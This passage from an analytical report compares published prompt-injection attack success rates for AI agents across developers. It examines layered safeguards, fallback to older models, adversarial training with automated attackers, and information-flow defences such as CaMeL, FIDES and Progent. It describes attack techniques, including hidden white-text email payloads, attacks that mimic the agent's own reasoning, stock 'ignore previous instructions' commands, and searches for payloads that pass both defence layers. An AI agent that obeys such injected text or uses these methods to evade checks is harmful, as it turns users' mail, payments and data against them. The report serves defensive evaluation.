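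| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

When Opus 5 launched in July, its published attack success rate in coding was 0.56%. Less than six weeks later, a stronger attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts, and at least once in every scenario. The published rate rose more than 160-fold because the attacker was stronger, not because Opus 5 had become less robust.

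Anthropic says the new attacker represents a "highly permissive threat model" and not the attacks it expects in practice, because Gray Swan trains Shade on the same scenarios used to test it. That is a reasonable caution about the absolute rates, but it can't explain the difference between the two columns, since the earlier Shade also trained on these 40 scenarios. Anthropic plans to make the stronger version its main coding test, even though this makes its models look worse.

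The ranking within the stronger column is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't identify the models that the new Shade trained against. If Opus 5 was among them and Sonnet 5 wasn't, Opus 5 would be at the same disadvantage as models included in a public competition.

Changes like this make the trend over several releases hard to interpret. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. In computer use with thinking on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt (57.1% with safeguards). The comparable figure for Opus 4.8 was 50% (7 of 14 scenarios), and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one scenario. Computer use has probably become safer. In coding, the attack success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8, which may reflect a real decline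 in robustness, a better attacker or both.

### What the safeguards add

Anthropic's products defend against injection mainly with the probes on incoming content and a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination "auto mode". In the inbox example, the probes might catch the white text in the email, and the classifier might stop the forwarding.

The combination worked very well in the browser. In July, about 406 of 1,290 attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. In coding, the probes alone were less effective, cutting Opus 4.8's attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%. Against the stronger Shade, they stopped about four out of five otherwise successful attempts on Opus 5, but attackers still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

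These tests don't quite match the configurations that people use. Claude Cowork, the desktop agent in which Anthropic ran the browser test, always has the probes on. The "without safeguards" column therefore describes a configuration that Cowork users never have, and no column covers users who have the probes but not auto mode. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, but the coding tests measured only the probes, so the default product is probably safer than the 12.80% for Fable 5.1 suggests.

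The injection tables also leave out how often the safeguards interrupt harmless work.

### Whether the layers fail independently

In July, Anthropic wrote that the two layers act on incoming data and outgoing actions "so that the two layers fail independently". If that were true in the statistical sense, the chance that both miss an attack would be a simple product:

Pr(both miss) = Pr(probes miss) × Pr(classifier misses)

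Two layers that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25%. The general rule, which holds with or without independence, is:

Pr(both miss) = Pr(probes miss) × Pr(classifier misses, given that the probes missed)

Suppose the probes and the classifier each miss 5% of all attacks, but the classifier misses half of the attacks that get past the probes. Then 2.5% of attacks get past both layers, ten times the 0.25% that would if the layers' misses were independent. In the worst case, both layers miss exactly the same attacks and the second adds nothing.

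An attack has to get past both layers, which look at different evidence. This helps against crude attacks, since disguising an instruction in an email doesn't disguise the act of sending a mailbox to a stranger. But acting at different points doesn't make the layers' failures independent. The invoice with a false account number, mentioned earlier, would probably pass both layers for the same reason: it contains no instruction for the probes to detect, and the payment looks ordinary to the classifier.

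Attackers who practise on a test account can also search for payloads that pass both layers. If 0.25% of payloads do, 1,000 attempts should turn up two or three. Even if the layers fail independently on random payloads, that offers little protection against an attacker who chooses payloads deliberately.

Anthropic's browser results can't settle the matter, because they show only the combined effect of the layers. The coding results do allow a related check, on whether the probes and the model itself fail independently. If they did, the probes would let through about the same share of successful attacks whichever model they protected:

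Share let through = rate with probes / rate without probes

Against the stronger Shade, this share was 18.21 / 90.93 = 20% for Opus 5, but 15.76 / 19.47 = 81% for Sonnet 5. The probes missed most of the attacks that were good enough to fool Sonnet 5, the more robust model. The difference may also have arisen because Shade sent the two models different payloads, or because the probes work differently on different models. Whatever the cause, multiplying Sonnet 5's rate without probes by the 20% measured on Opus 5 would have predicted a protected rate of 3.9%, when the actual rate was 15.76%.

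Anthropic could test the claim about the two layers directly by taking attacks that succeed against the unprotected model and counting how many the probes miss, how many the classifier misses and how many both miss.

### When an older model answers

The classifiers for dangerous requests, which are unrelated to prompt injection, sometimes pass a request to an older model. In Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 answers when the classifier for hacking blocks a request. Anthropic used to test models without this arrangement, but it now requires outside testers to keep the blocking classifiers on, so the September results include anything the older model did.

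In the coding tests against the earlier Shade, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid answers when Fable 5.1 was tested and 99% when Fable 5 was tested. The two models' attack success rates, 9.26% and 9.70%, are so close because both are essentially measurements of Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded.

The stronger version of Shade produced the same pattern. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, including every one in which the attack succeeded. This implies that nearly 90% of the attacks on the older model succeeded, while none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A safeguard against misuse by the user had made the product much more vulnerable to attacks by outsiders. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

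The 2,826 requests were the ones that the hacking classifier had let through, so they presumably looked less like attacks than the rest. The results therefore don't show that Fable 5.1 itself is almost immune, because it might not have resisted the other requests. Testing the model with the fallback switched off would answer that question, but the existing test is a better guide to what a customer gets.

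Opus 5 has the same kind of fallback, but failures by the older model, Opus 4.8, can't fully explain Opus 5's 90.93% failure rate. Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the answers in the test with the earlier version of Shade. Even if it had given the same share again and failed every time, Opus 5 would have had to fail on about 79% of the remaining requests.

The fallback occurred less often in the browser, where Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts on Fable 5.1, but it still accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About 17% of attempts succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered, compared with under 1% when Fable 5.1 did. On the IPI benchmark, the two models did about equally well. One reason for the gap in the browser may be that Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, so the fallback gives Shade a target more like the ones it was trained on.

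Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 for hacking requests and to Opus 5 for biology requests. According to Help Net Security, its hacking classifiers blocked about 60% fewer requests in early use than Fable 5.1's did. Fewer requests should therefore go to Opus 4.8, which could lower the product's injection success rate even if Fable 5.2 were no more robust than Fable 5.1. Comparing the two products would require the share of requests that fall back as well as the success rate.

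### OpenAI's 99.79%

In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra had a defender success rate of 99.79%, meaning 0.21% of attacks succeeded. This is a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.23%, and it is probably real because OpenAI ran its test on both models.

OpenAI's 0.21% for Astra can't be meaningfully compared with the Anthropic rates below, because none of those tests used the same attacker or set of scenarios as OpenAI's. Opus 5's September rates with thinking and without injection safeguards were 0.18% in computer use, 2.09% in the browser, and 2.68% or 90.93% in coding, depending on the version of Shade. Astra could look slightly worse than Opus 5, 13 times better or more than 400 times better, depending on which rate is used.

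The tests differ most in the attacker they use. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, which also supplied attacks for Astra's training, so Astra had trained against this type of attacker. OpenAI took half the prompts in its test of known jailbreaks from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it mentions no such precaution for injection. Shade, by contrast, had trained on the test scenarios but had not yet targeted the newest Claude model.

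OpenAI also averages over queries and gives one figure for all surfaces. Its account of the test doesn't give the number of scenarios or attempts, or whether product safeguards were on. A rate of 0.21% could mean that every scenario fails about once in 500 attempts, or that about one scenario in 500 fails every time. These are very different risks, as the clustering in Anthropic's results shows.

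VentureBeat objected to this kind of comparison when Opus 4.8 came out. At the time, OpenAI had disclosed only a single score, 0.963, for known attacks on one surface, and Anthropic's most striking figure was the 31.5% in the browser. OpenAI has since added the GPT-Red tests with GPT-5.6, dropped two older tests on which recent models scored almost perfectly, and published Astra's result on the IPI benchmark. That benchmark is the better basis for comparison, and Astra did worse on it than Anthropic's recent models.

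### What Google and Meta publish

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper on training Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect injection. A month later, Google (2025) listed the layers of defence around the model, including classifiers for injected content, the removal of suspicious links, requests for the user's confirmation and notices to users about attacks it had stopped. Google said these layers make attacks more difficult and expensive, but it gave no figures, so a reader can't tell whether the cost of an attack rose from $10 to $20 or to $20,000.

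The launch documents for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number, as VentureBeat noted. Google's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses a framework that covers weapons, cybersecurity, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, with some exploratory work on misalignment, but does not include prompt injection as a domain. Google presumably treats it as ordinary product security, which would explain the omission even if Google did test for it.

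Google's researchers have been much more open than the company has been in its launch documents. Their study of agent teams is as unflattering as anything in Anthropic's cards. But most of its results are for models without the product's external protections, and the small test with those protections on used an older model, so the study provides little evidence of how well the newest product resists serious attacks.

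Less is public about Meta's products. Its Rule of Two is a design rule, not a measurement, and the IPI score for its Muse Spark model comes from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not have had safeguards on, so it is unclear which configuration the score applies to.

A developer's decision not to publish failure rates is not evidence that its product is weak, and publishing them can harm the company. VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.8 led with the 31% of browser attacks that succeeded without safeguards, although nobody uses Claude Cowork that way. With auto mode, the figure was 0.08%. A developer that publishes nothing avoids such headlines, and buyers who compare only published failure rates will tend to favor it.

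### Live bug bounties

Nearly all the attacks in these tables were developed on other models. The IPI attacks come from past competitions. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged against the latest one. In at least the September version of the browser test, the attacks came from testing Opus 4.7, although VentureBeat described the attacker as adapting in real time. Developers therefore mostly test a new model with attacks that suited its predecessors, which probably makes each release look like an improvement.

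A live bug bounty fills part of this gap because people attack the new model itself. Anthropic ran a week-long bounty for Opus 4.8. It has also given such a bounty its own section in a system card, before the results for coding, computer use and browsing.

The bounty's results are harder to interpret than Shade's. It lasted only a week, and a different group of participants might have found more or fewer attacks. Different people will test the next model, so a bounty is a poor way to measure progress between releases. It is more useful as a check on the automated tests. If Shade finds almost nothing and a few dozen people find many attacks within days, Shade's low success rate was mostly due to its own limitations rather than the model's robustness.

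Anthropic launched Opus 5 without the bounty test. It wrote in a footnote to the model's card that it was still setting up the bounty and would add the results later. The September card for Fable 5.1 has no bounty results either, though it includes the tests in which the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios.

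## Training against the tests and the ageing of benchmarks

Developers train the next model on the attacks that testers find, and often test that model with the same kind of attack. The training makes products safer but makes a good score harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to resist one attacker's usual methods and little else.

### From Atlas to GPT-Red

The training loop has four steps:

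1. An attacker, usually an automated one, tries payloads on the current model and keeps those that work.
2. The developer puts these payloads back into their tasks and trains the model to finish the user's work without obeying them.
3. The developer tests the retrained model.
4. The attacker looks for payloads that work on the retrained model, and the loop starts again.

Training requires a score for each attempt. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give a simple one:

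reward = U × (1 − V)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and V, as before, is 1 if the attacker reaches their goal. An agent that stops working whenever it sees something suspicious scores 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker.

This roughly follows the method Mądry and colleagues used to train image classifiers, but it lacks their evidence that the search for attacks came close to the worst case. The model therefore learns to resist only the attacks the search found and similar ones.

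The December 2025 update to the Atlas browser resulted from this loop. When OpenAI retrained the agent, it prioritized attacks that still worked. It also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. One of the attacks it used was the email that made the agent send a resignation letter. OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so its account doesn't show how much the update helped.

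OpenAI's newer attacker, GPT-Red, learns by self-play, training at the same time as the models it attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The system picks a task, a defending model, an attacker's goal and a place for the payload, such as one search result. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds and submits a final version. Automated checks reject payloads that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.

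Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treated the attacker's plan as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of attacks of this kind, while GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

When OpenAI tried self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths made the attacker search for weaknesses specific to each one. In a run with nine defenders, attacks found on one did not always work on the others. This variety matters because a model trained against only one kind of attack is less likely to learn to resist others.

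### Why the score can outrun robustness

A test's attack success rate is a weighted average over techniques:

ASR = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here w is a technique's share of the attacks in the test, and p is how often that technique works. If the same attacker supplies the attacks for both training and the test, training tends to lower p most for the techniques with the largest w.

Suppose ten techniques each work half the time, and an attacker uses two of them for 90% of its payloads and the other eight for the rest. After training, those two work 1% of the time and the other eight still work half the time. The same attacker's success rate falls from 50% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, but someone who uses only the other eight techniques succeeds as often as before.

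Testers can check for this by keeping some payloads, tasks or attackers out of the training. New payloads from the same attacker show whether the model has merely memorised wording, and new tasks show whether its resistance carries over to other settings. To find out whether the model resists techniques that the training attacker rarely or never used, testers need a held-out attacker, one that supplied no training data. Even a held-out attacker may share many techniques with the training attacker if the two are built on similar models.

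OpenAI's tests separate training from testing to different degrees.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacker kept out of training? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, strongest attacks | GPT-Red | No |
| GPT-5.6, new datasets and all coding-agent tasks | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6, competition scenarios | GPT-Red | No |
| GPT-5.6, replayed competition attacks | People | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed jailbreaks | Attacking models | For half the prompts |
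| GPT-6 Astra, multi-turn jailbreaks | Adaptive attackers | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, internal injection tests | GPT-Red | OpenAI mentions no held-out attacker |

For the "strongest attacks" test, OpenAI ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For other tests, it held out some datasets and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks across these tests. TechRepublic reports that 3.77% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's main indirect-injection tests, which means it resisted about 96%. The gap doesn't prove that the model had learned to resist only familiar attacks, because OpenAI chose some of the held-out attacks for their strength, and Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors and ambiguous cases can keep any model from a perfect score.

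The replayed human attacks come from the late-2025 indirect-injection competition described earlier. None of them worked on GPT-5.6. But on the IPI benchmark, attacks from competitions in early 2026 had a 27.0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. The extra attempts and different scenarios explain some of that difference, but the perfect result on the 2025 attacks was still a poor predictor of how the model would do against newer ones.

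OpenAI says the attackers in its multi-turn jailbreak test of Astra were "quite different" from those used in training. The injection section of Astra's card contains no such statement, and the internal injection tests are the GPT-Red tests introduced with GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have tested with a different version of GPT-Red than it used in training, but the card doesn't mention one.

The external benchmark is therefore a useful check. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, GPT-Red's success rate fell about eighteenfold, while the success rate on the IPI benchmark fell about threefold. The metrics could explain part of the difference, since a rate over 15 attempts can hide improvement on single attempts. But the difference would also arise if training had helped most against GPT-Red, which supplied the training attacks.

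### More attacks, weaker defence

He and colleagues tested whether an attacker that finds more successful attacks also produces better training data. They ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and their own, PIPETTE, on 560 practice tasks. All three learn by reinforcement learning. They then trained two small open models on the successful attacks in two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to copy the actions it took when there was no payload. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the tasks itself and earns the reward described above.

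They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that were not in the training data: one fixed attack and two adaptive searches of about 250 attempts per case. The table shows the highest of the three success rates.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found on Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
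| Qwen3-4B after supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacks found on Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded on about twice as many of the practice tasks as RL-Hammer's did (68.75% against 33.39%). Yet the model was much easier to hijack after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks than after training on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's attacks also gave worse protection in both comparisons on Llama, and slightly better protection in the remaining one on Qwen.

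The evidence against PISmith is weaker than it looks. The gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is 19 successes against 11, out of 40 cases each. If the cases were independent, two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least that much about one time in 12. The other three gaps are only one or two cases each. The researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't apply to AgentDojo as a whole.

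The Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's data may have been so much harder to hijack partly because it did less. Without any attack, it completed 54.64% of user tasks, compared with 60.82% for the one trained on PISmith's data.

The comparison with PIPETTE is more convincing. Its attacks produced the most robust model in all four settings, and most of the gaps are larger. PIPETTE also found the most attacks, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. The study supports the narrower claim that the number of successful attacks is an unreliable measure of how much a model can learn from them.

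### Rewordings of the same trick

He and colleagues think that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept repeating a few techniques, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers include rewards or adjustments to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's creators had reported that it could earn its variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith encourages varied word choice, but does so less once its attacks start working.

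To measure the variety of techniques, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They condensed these descriptions into a "dictionary" of up to 32 techniques. A second model then scored how well the dictionary explained attacks from a separate collection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). This score, E, should rise as an attacker's collection grows if the attacker keeps discovering techniques that other attackers also use.

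For RL-Hammer, E levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising early and sometimes fell. PIPETTE reached about 0.60 and 0.77. It got there with an extra reward for each attempt:

coverage reward = V × (1 − E)

The attacker earns this reward only if the attack works and the dictionary doesn't already explain it. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new technique no longer earns the reward once the dictionary includes it.

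This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Both older attackers levelled off, which helps explain why PIPETTE's data was better than theirs, but not why PISmith's data was worse than RL-Hammer's. Nobody has compared the judge's scores with human ones. The researchers say they haven't shown that narrow coverage is the only cause.

Rewarding novelty dates back to at least 2024, when *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* described an attacker that earned rewards for attacks unlike its past attempts. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google's red-teaming of Gemini 4 also rewards new techniques, but Google hasn't published a list of techniques or any coverage figures.

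Coverage figures from different testers would be hard to compare because there is no agreed list of techniques. *SoK* (2026), which breaks injection attacks into techniques, matches its categories with an earlier list of 35 techniques drawn from practitioners. Some entries on the earlier list fit two or more of the new categories. A tester can therefore increase the number of techniques covered by dividing them more finely. A more useful report would list the techniques tried and give the number of attempts and successes for each.

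### When every model passes

OpenAI's Connectors test used known attacks hidden in data from connected services such as email. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (August 2026) lists scores of 0.998, 1.000, 0.998 and 1.000 for four models, where 1 is perfect. The next month, OpenAI dropped this test and its Search and Function-Calling test because recent models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. Anthropic had already stopped reporting ART for the same reason.

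These near-perfect scores are evidence of real progress. Attackers who copy old payloads now have little chance against the leading models, and many real attackers probably do copy them. But the scores provide almost no evidence about new attacks. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1.000 on the Connectors test, yet OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced the attacker of the same name, reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

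A saturated test can also hide large differences between defences. He and colleagues compared two training methods on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded 0.52% of the time against the model trained with SecOPD and 0.48% against the one trained with PIPETTE. The stronger adaptive search succeeded in 12 of the 40 hard cases against the SecOPD model and 2 against the PIPETTE model.

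When scores are near the maximum, grading errors become as important as real failures. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one successful attack, but a person who checked it found that it had failed. Errors like this could easily account for a difference between scores of 0.998 and 1.000.

When a new test replaces a saturated one, a reader who sees a perfect score on the old test and a lower score on the new one can't tell how much the model changed. Scores on a test that keeps its name may not be comparable either. According to *Gray Swan*, Gray Swan and Anthropic corrected grading problems in ART, and the published results for Claude Mythos Preview use the new grading. OpenAI also warns that scores for its older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Comparing models within one system card is therefore safer than assembling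 a trend from several.

A test that no longer distinguishes between models can still catch a model that gets worse. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing on new models for this reason. Developers could do the same with retired injection tests and report any failures.

### Old attackers and new models

Attacks developed on an older model can make a newer one look much better even if it is no more robust. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 10% of all payloads, and being vulnerable to a payload is independent between the models. A tester collects 1,000 payloads that work on the older model. All 1,000 work on the older model again, but only about 100 work on the newer one, which now looks ten times as robust. (Real models share weaknesses, so the effect would usually be smaller.)

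OpenAI acknowledges this about its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra. It says it expects GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower because the attackers designed the prompts to break earlier models. The results support the claim that Astra resists the old attacks, but they exaggerate the gap between Astra and its predecessors.

Letting the attacker adapt to the new model reduces the problem, but an adaptive attacker can also become outdated. Wallace and colleagues saved versions of their attacker and defender at different stages of self-play and tested them against each other. Early attackers did poorly, and later ones were generally better at breaking any given defender. If a developer kept using an early attacker, its success rate would keep falling as the models improved, even though stronger attackers had long existed.

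Updating the attacker creates the opposite problem, because a higher success rate may then reflect a better attacker. If M₁ and M₂ are an old and a new model, and A₁ and A₂ an old and a new attacker, the change in the published rate r has two parts:

r(A₂, M₂) − r(A₁, M₁) = [r(A₁, M₂) − r(A₁, M₁)] + [r(A₂, M₂) − r(A₁, M₂)]

The first bracket is the change in the model as measured by the old attacker. The second is the effect of switching attackers.

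In Anthropic's September coding results, discussed earlier, the stronger Shade's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, from 86.87% against Claude Fable 5 to 56.87% against Fable 5.1. The earlier Shade's rate barely changed, from 9.70% to 9.26%, probably because its tests mostly measured the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Comparing the earlier Shade's result against Fable 5 with the stronger Shade's result against Fable 5.1 would make the newer product look much worse, but the whole increase of 47 points comes from switching attackers.

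The old attacker is better for checking that a new release hasn't lost protection, while the new one is better for judging today's risk. To measure progress as well, a developer has to run the new attacker on its older models. Outside testers can do this only while those models remain available.

New attackers may also become harder to train. He et al. expect that a well-defended model could leave an automated attacker with too few successes to learn from. Wallace et al. instead expect stronger defenders to help train stronger attackers, which would then help train the next defenders. If an attacker stops finding successful attacks, its developer can't tell from that result alone whether the model has become very robust or the attacker has stopped learning. Testing the model with human attackers, or with an automated attacker from another organisation, would help the developer find out.

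## Security properties enforced by design

A developer who trains a model against known attacks can't tell how it will do against an attacker nobody has built yet. The alternative is to assume that an attacker will sometimes take over the model, and to surround it with ordinary software that limits what a hijacked model can do. The developer can then state a property exactly, for example:

*Data labelled untrusted never determines the recipient of an email.*

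Software can restrict where an email's recipient address may come from by checking a label that records the address's source before each email is sent. The check ignores the payload's wording, so if the labels are correct, the property holds for every payload. This makes it a worst-case guarantee, but it covers only one argument of one tool and doesn't ensure that the email's text is true or harmless.

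### Separating the plan from the data

Many of these designs build on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" pattern, which splits the agent into two models. A privileged model can call tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools.

A team that included two of AgentDojo's creators turned the pattern into a working system, CaMeL, in 2025. The planning model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and their environment, then writes a Python program containing every tool call the agent may make (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). An interpreter runs the program and, when a step requires reading text, passes the text to the quarantined model. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and checks this against a security policy before each tool call.

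The resulting guarantee is called control-flow integrity. An email can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step to the program. The policies address attacks that corrupt a value without changing the plan. If the plan is to find a supplier's address in the mail and send an order there, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and only a policy about recipients would stop the order from going there.

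Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches two labels to data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent derives new data from x and y, the labels combine:

integrity(x, y) = untrusted if x or y is untrusted

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

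If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee another, only Ben and Cal may read a text based on both. FIDES can't trace which words influenced a model's answer, so it gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read.

FIDES checks its policies just before each tool call. One policy permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Another permits the agent to send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner works step by step and may open untrusted text when it needs to. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the first policy blocks later consequential actions.

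Progent doesn't label data at all. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Progent* as a list of rules about tool calls, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice, with everything else blocked by default. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

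A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise requires approval. An attacker who fools the policy-writing model therefore can't expand the agent's permissions unless someone approves. However, this doesn't guarantee that the first policy was right.

### The inbox with labels

Suppose the user in the inbox example asks the agent to summarise the unread mail and email the summary to a colleague, Sara, whose address is in the request. With FIDES, the steps are:

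1. The planner calls the mail-reading tool. FIDES labels the emails' text untrusted and stores it in variables. The planner sees the variables' names but not the white text.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for a summary. This model may obey the payload, but it has no tool for forwarding mail. FIDES stores its answer in another untrusted variable.
3. The planner asks to send that variable to Sara. The decision to send and the address both came from the user, so they are trusted. The policy allows an untrusted message body, and the email goes out.
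4. If the planner had opened the emails itself and obeyed the payload, its request to forward private messages would have come from an untrusted context. FIDES would have blocked it or asked the user.

Some requests, such as adding any meeting proposed in an email to the calendar, are harder because the plan depends on what the email says. FIDES can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and show the planner only the answer. A yes or no can't carry an instruction to forward the mailbox, so a policy can allow the answer to trigger the calendar tool. The attacker can still control the answer and the meeting's details, and so add a false meeting to the calendar.

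### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Policy checks, text not hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Policy checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero. With the checks off but the text still hidden in variables, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open the text and act on it. The security guarantee therefore comes from the checks, and hiding the text mainly recovers some of the lost usefulness.

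Many of the tasks failed because FIDES is designed to block them. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the payment because those instructions are untrusted. FIDES would block the invoice with a false account number mentioned earlier, but it would also block a genuine invoice. Other failures were due to the model's errors, and a better model helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

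*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens. The drop in task completion was larger in *AutoDojo*'s tests, where CaMeL lost more completed tasks than any other defence on four of five models.

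All these designs do worse on tasks that their policies don't anticipate. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.7% and 36.7% of tasks without a defence, but less than 7% with Progent. AgentDyn reports that CaMeL completed no tasks and had an attack success rate of zero, which an agent that does nothing would also have.

### The cost in approvals

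*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to designs with guarantees. A task counts as failed if the protected agent would have needed approval, but the unprotected agent can do anything without asking. Real products often ask before consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals each design would need on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs.

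| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policy checks only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the researchers' extension of FIDES, gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can try to avoid policy violations. Its advantage was larger with o4-mini, where it needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

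Prudentia avoids some approvals by asking the user to endorse a text rather than approve each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But endorsing the email makes everything in it trusted, including any white text the user can't see. Asking fewer questions is therefore not automatically safer, because a wrong answer to one of them can do more harm.

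Progent asks about changes to the policy. On AgentDojo, 6% of the changes expanded the agent's permissions and so required approval.

### What the guarantees leave open

Progent reduced AgentDojo's attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in a test that simulated a careless user by automatically approving every policy expansion. The guarantee against unapproved expansions has no effect in that setting, so the 1.0% measures how well GPT-4o wrote the policies and how often those policies still permitted attacks. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero.

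A policy that works for email may also fail elsewhere. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a rule based on CaMeL to command-line agents, and tested each on five models with 200 cases per model. In nine of the ten comparisons, the confidence interval overlapped with that of the undefended agent. The paper limits this result to its own adaptations, and its CaMeL-style version omitted the interpreter and the quarantined model. A likely difficulty is that a single command can do many things, so it is hard to allow useful commands without allowing harmful ones.

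**Wrong labels.** These designs treat the user's request as trusted. If an attacker persuades the user to paste in a prompt, as in Anthropic's internal exercise, the malicious text gets a trusted label. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

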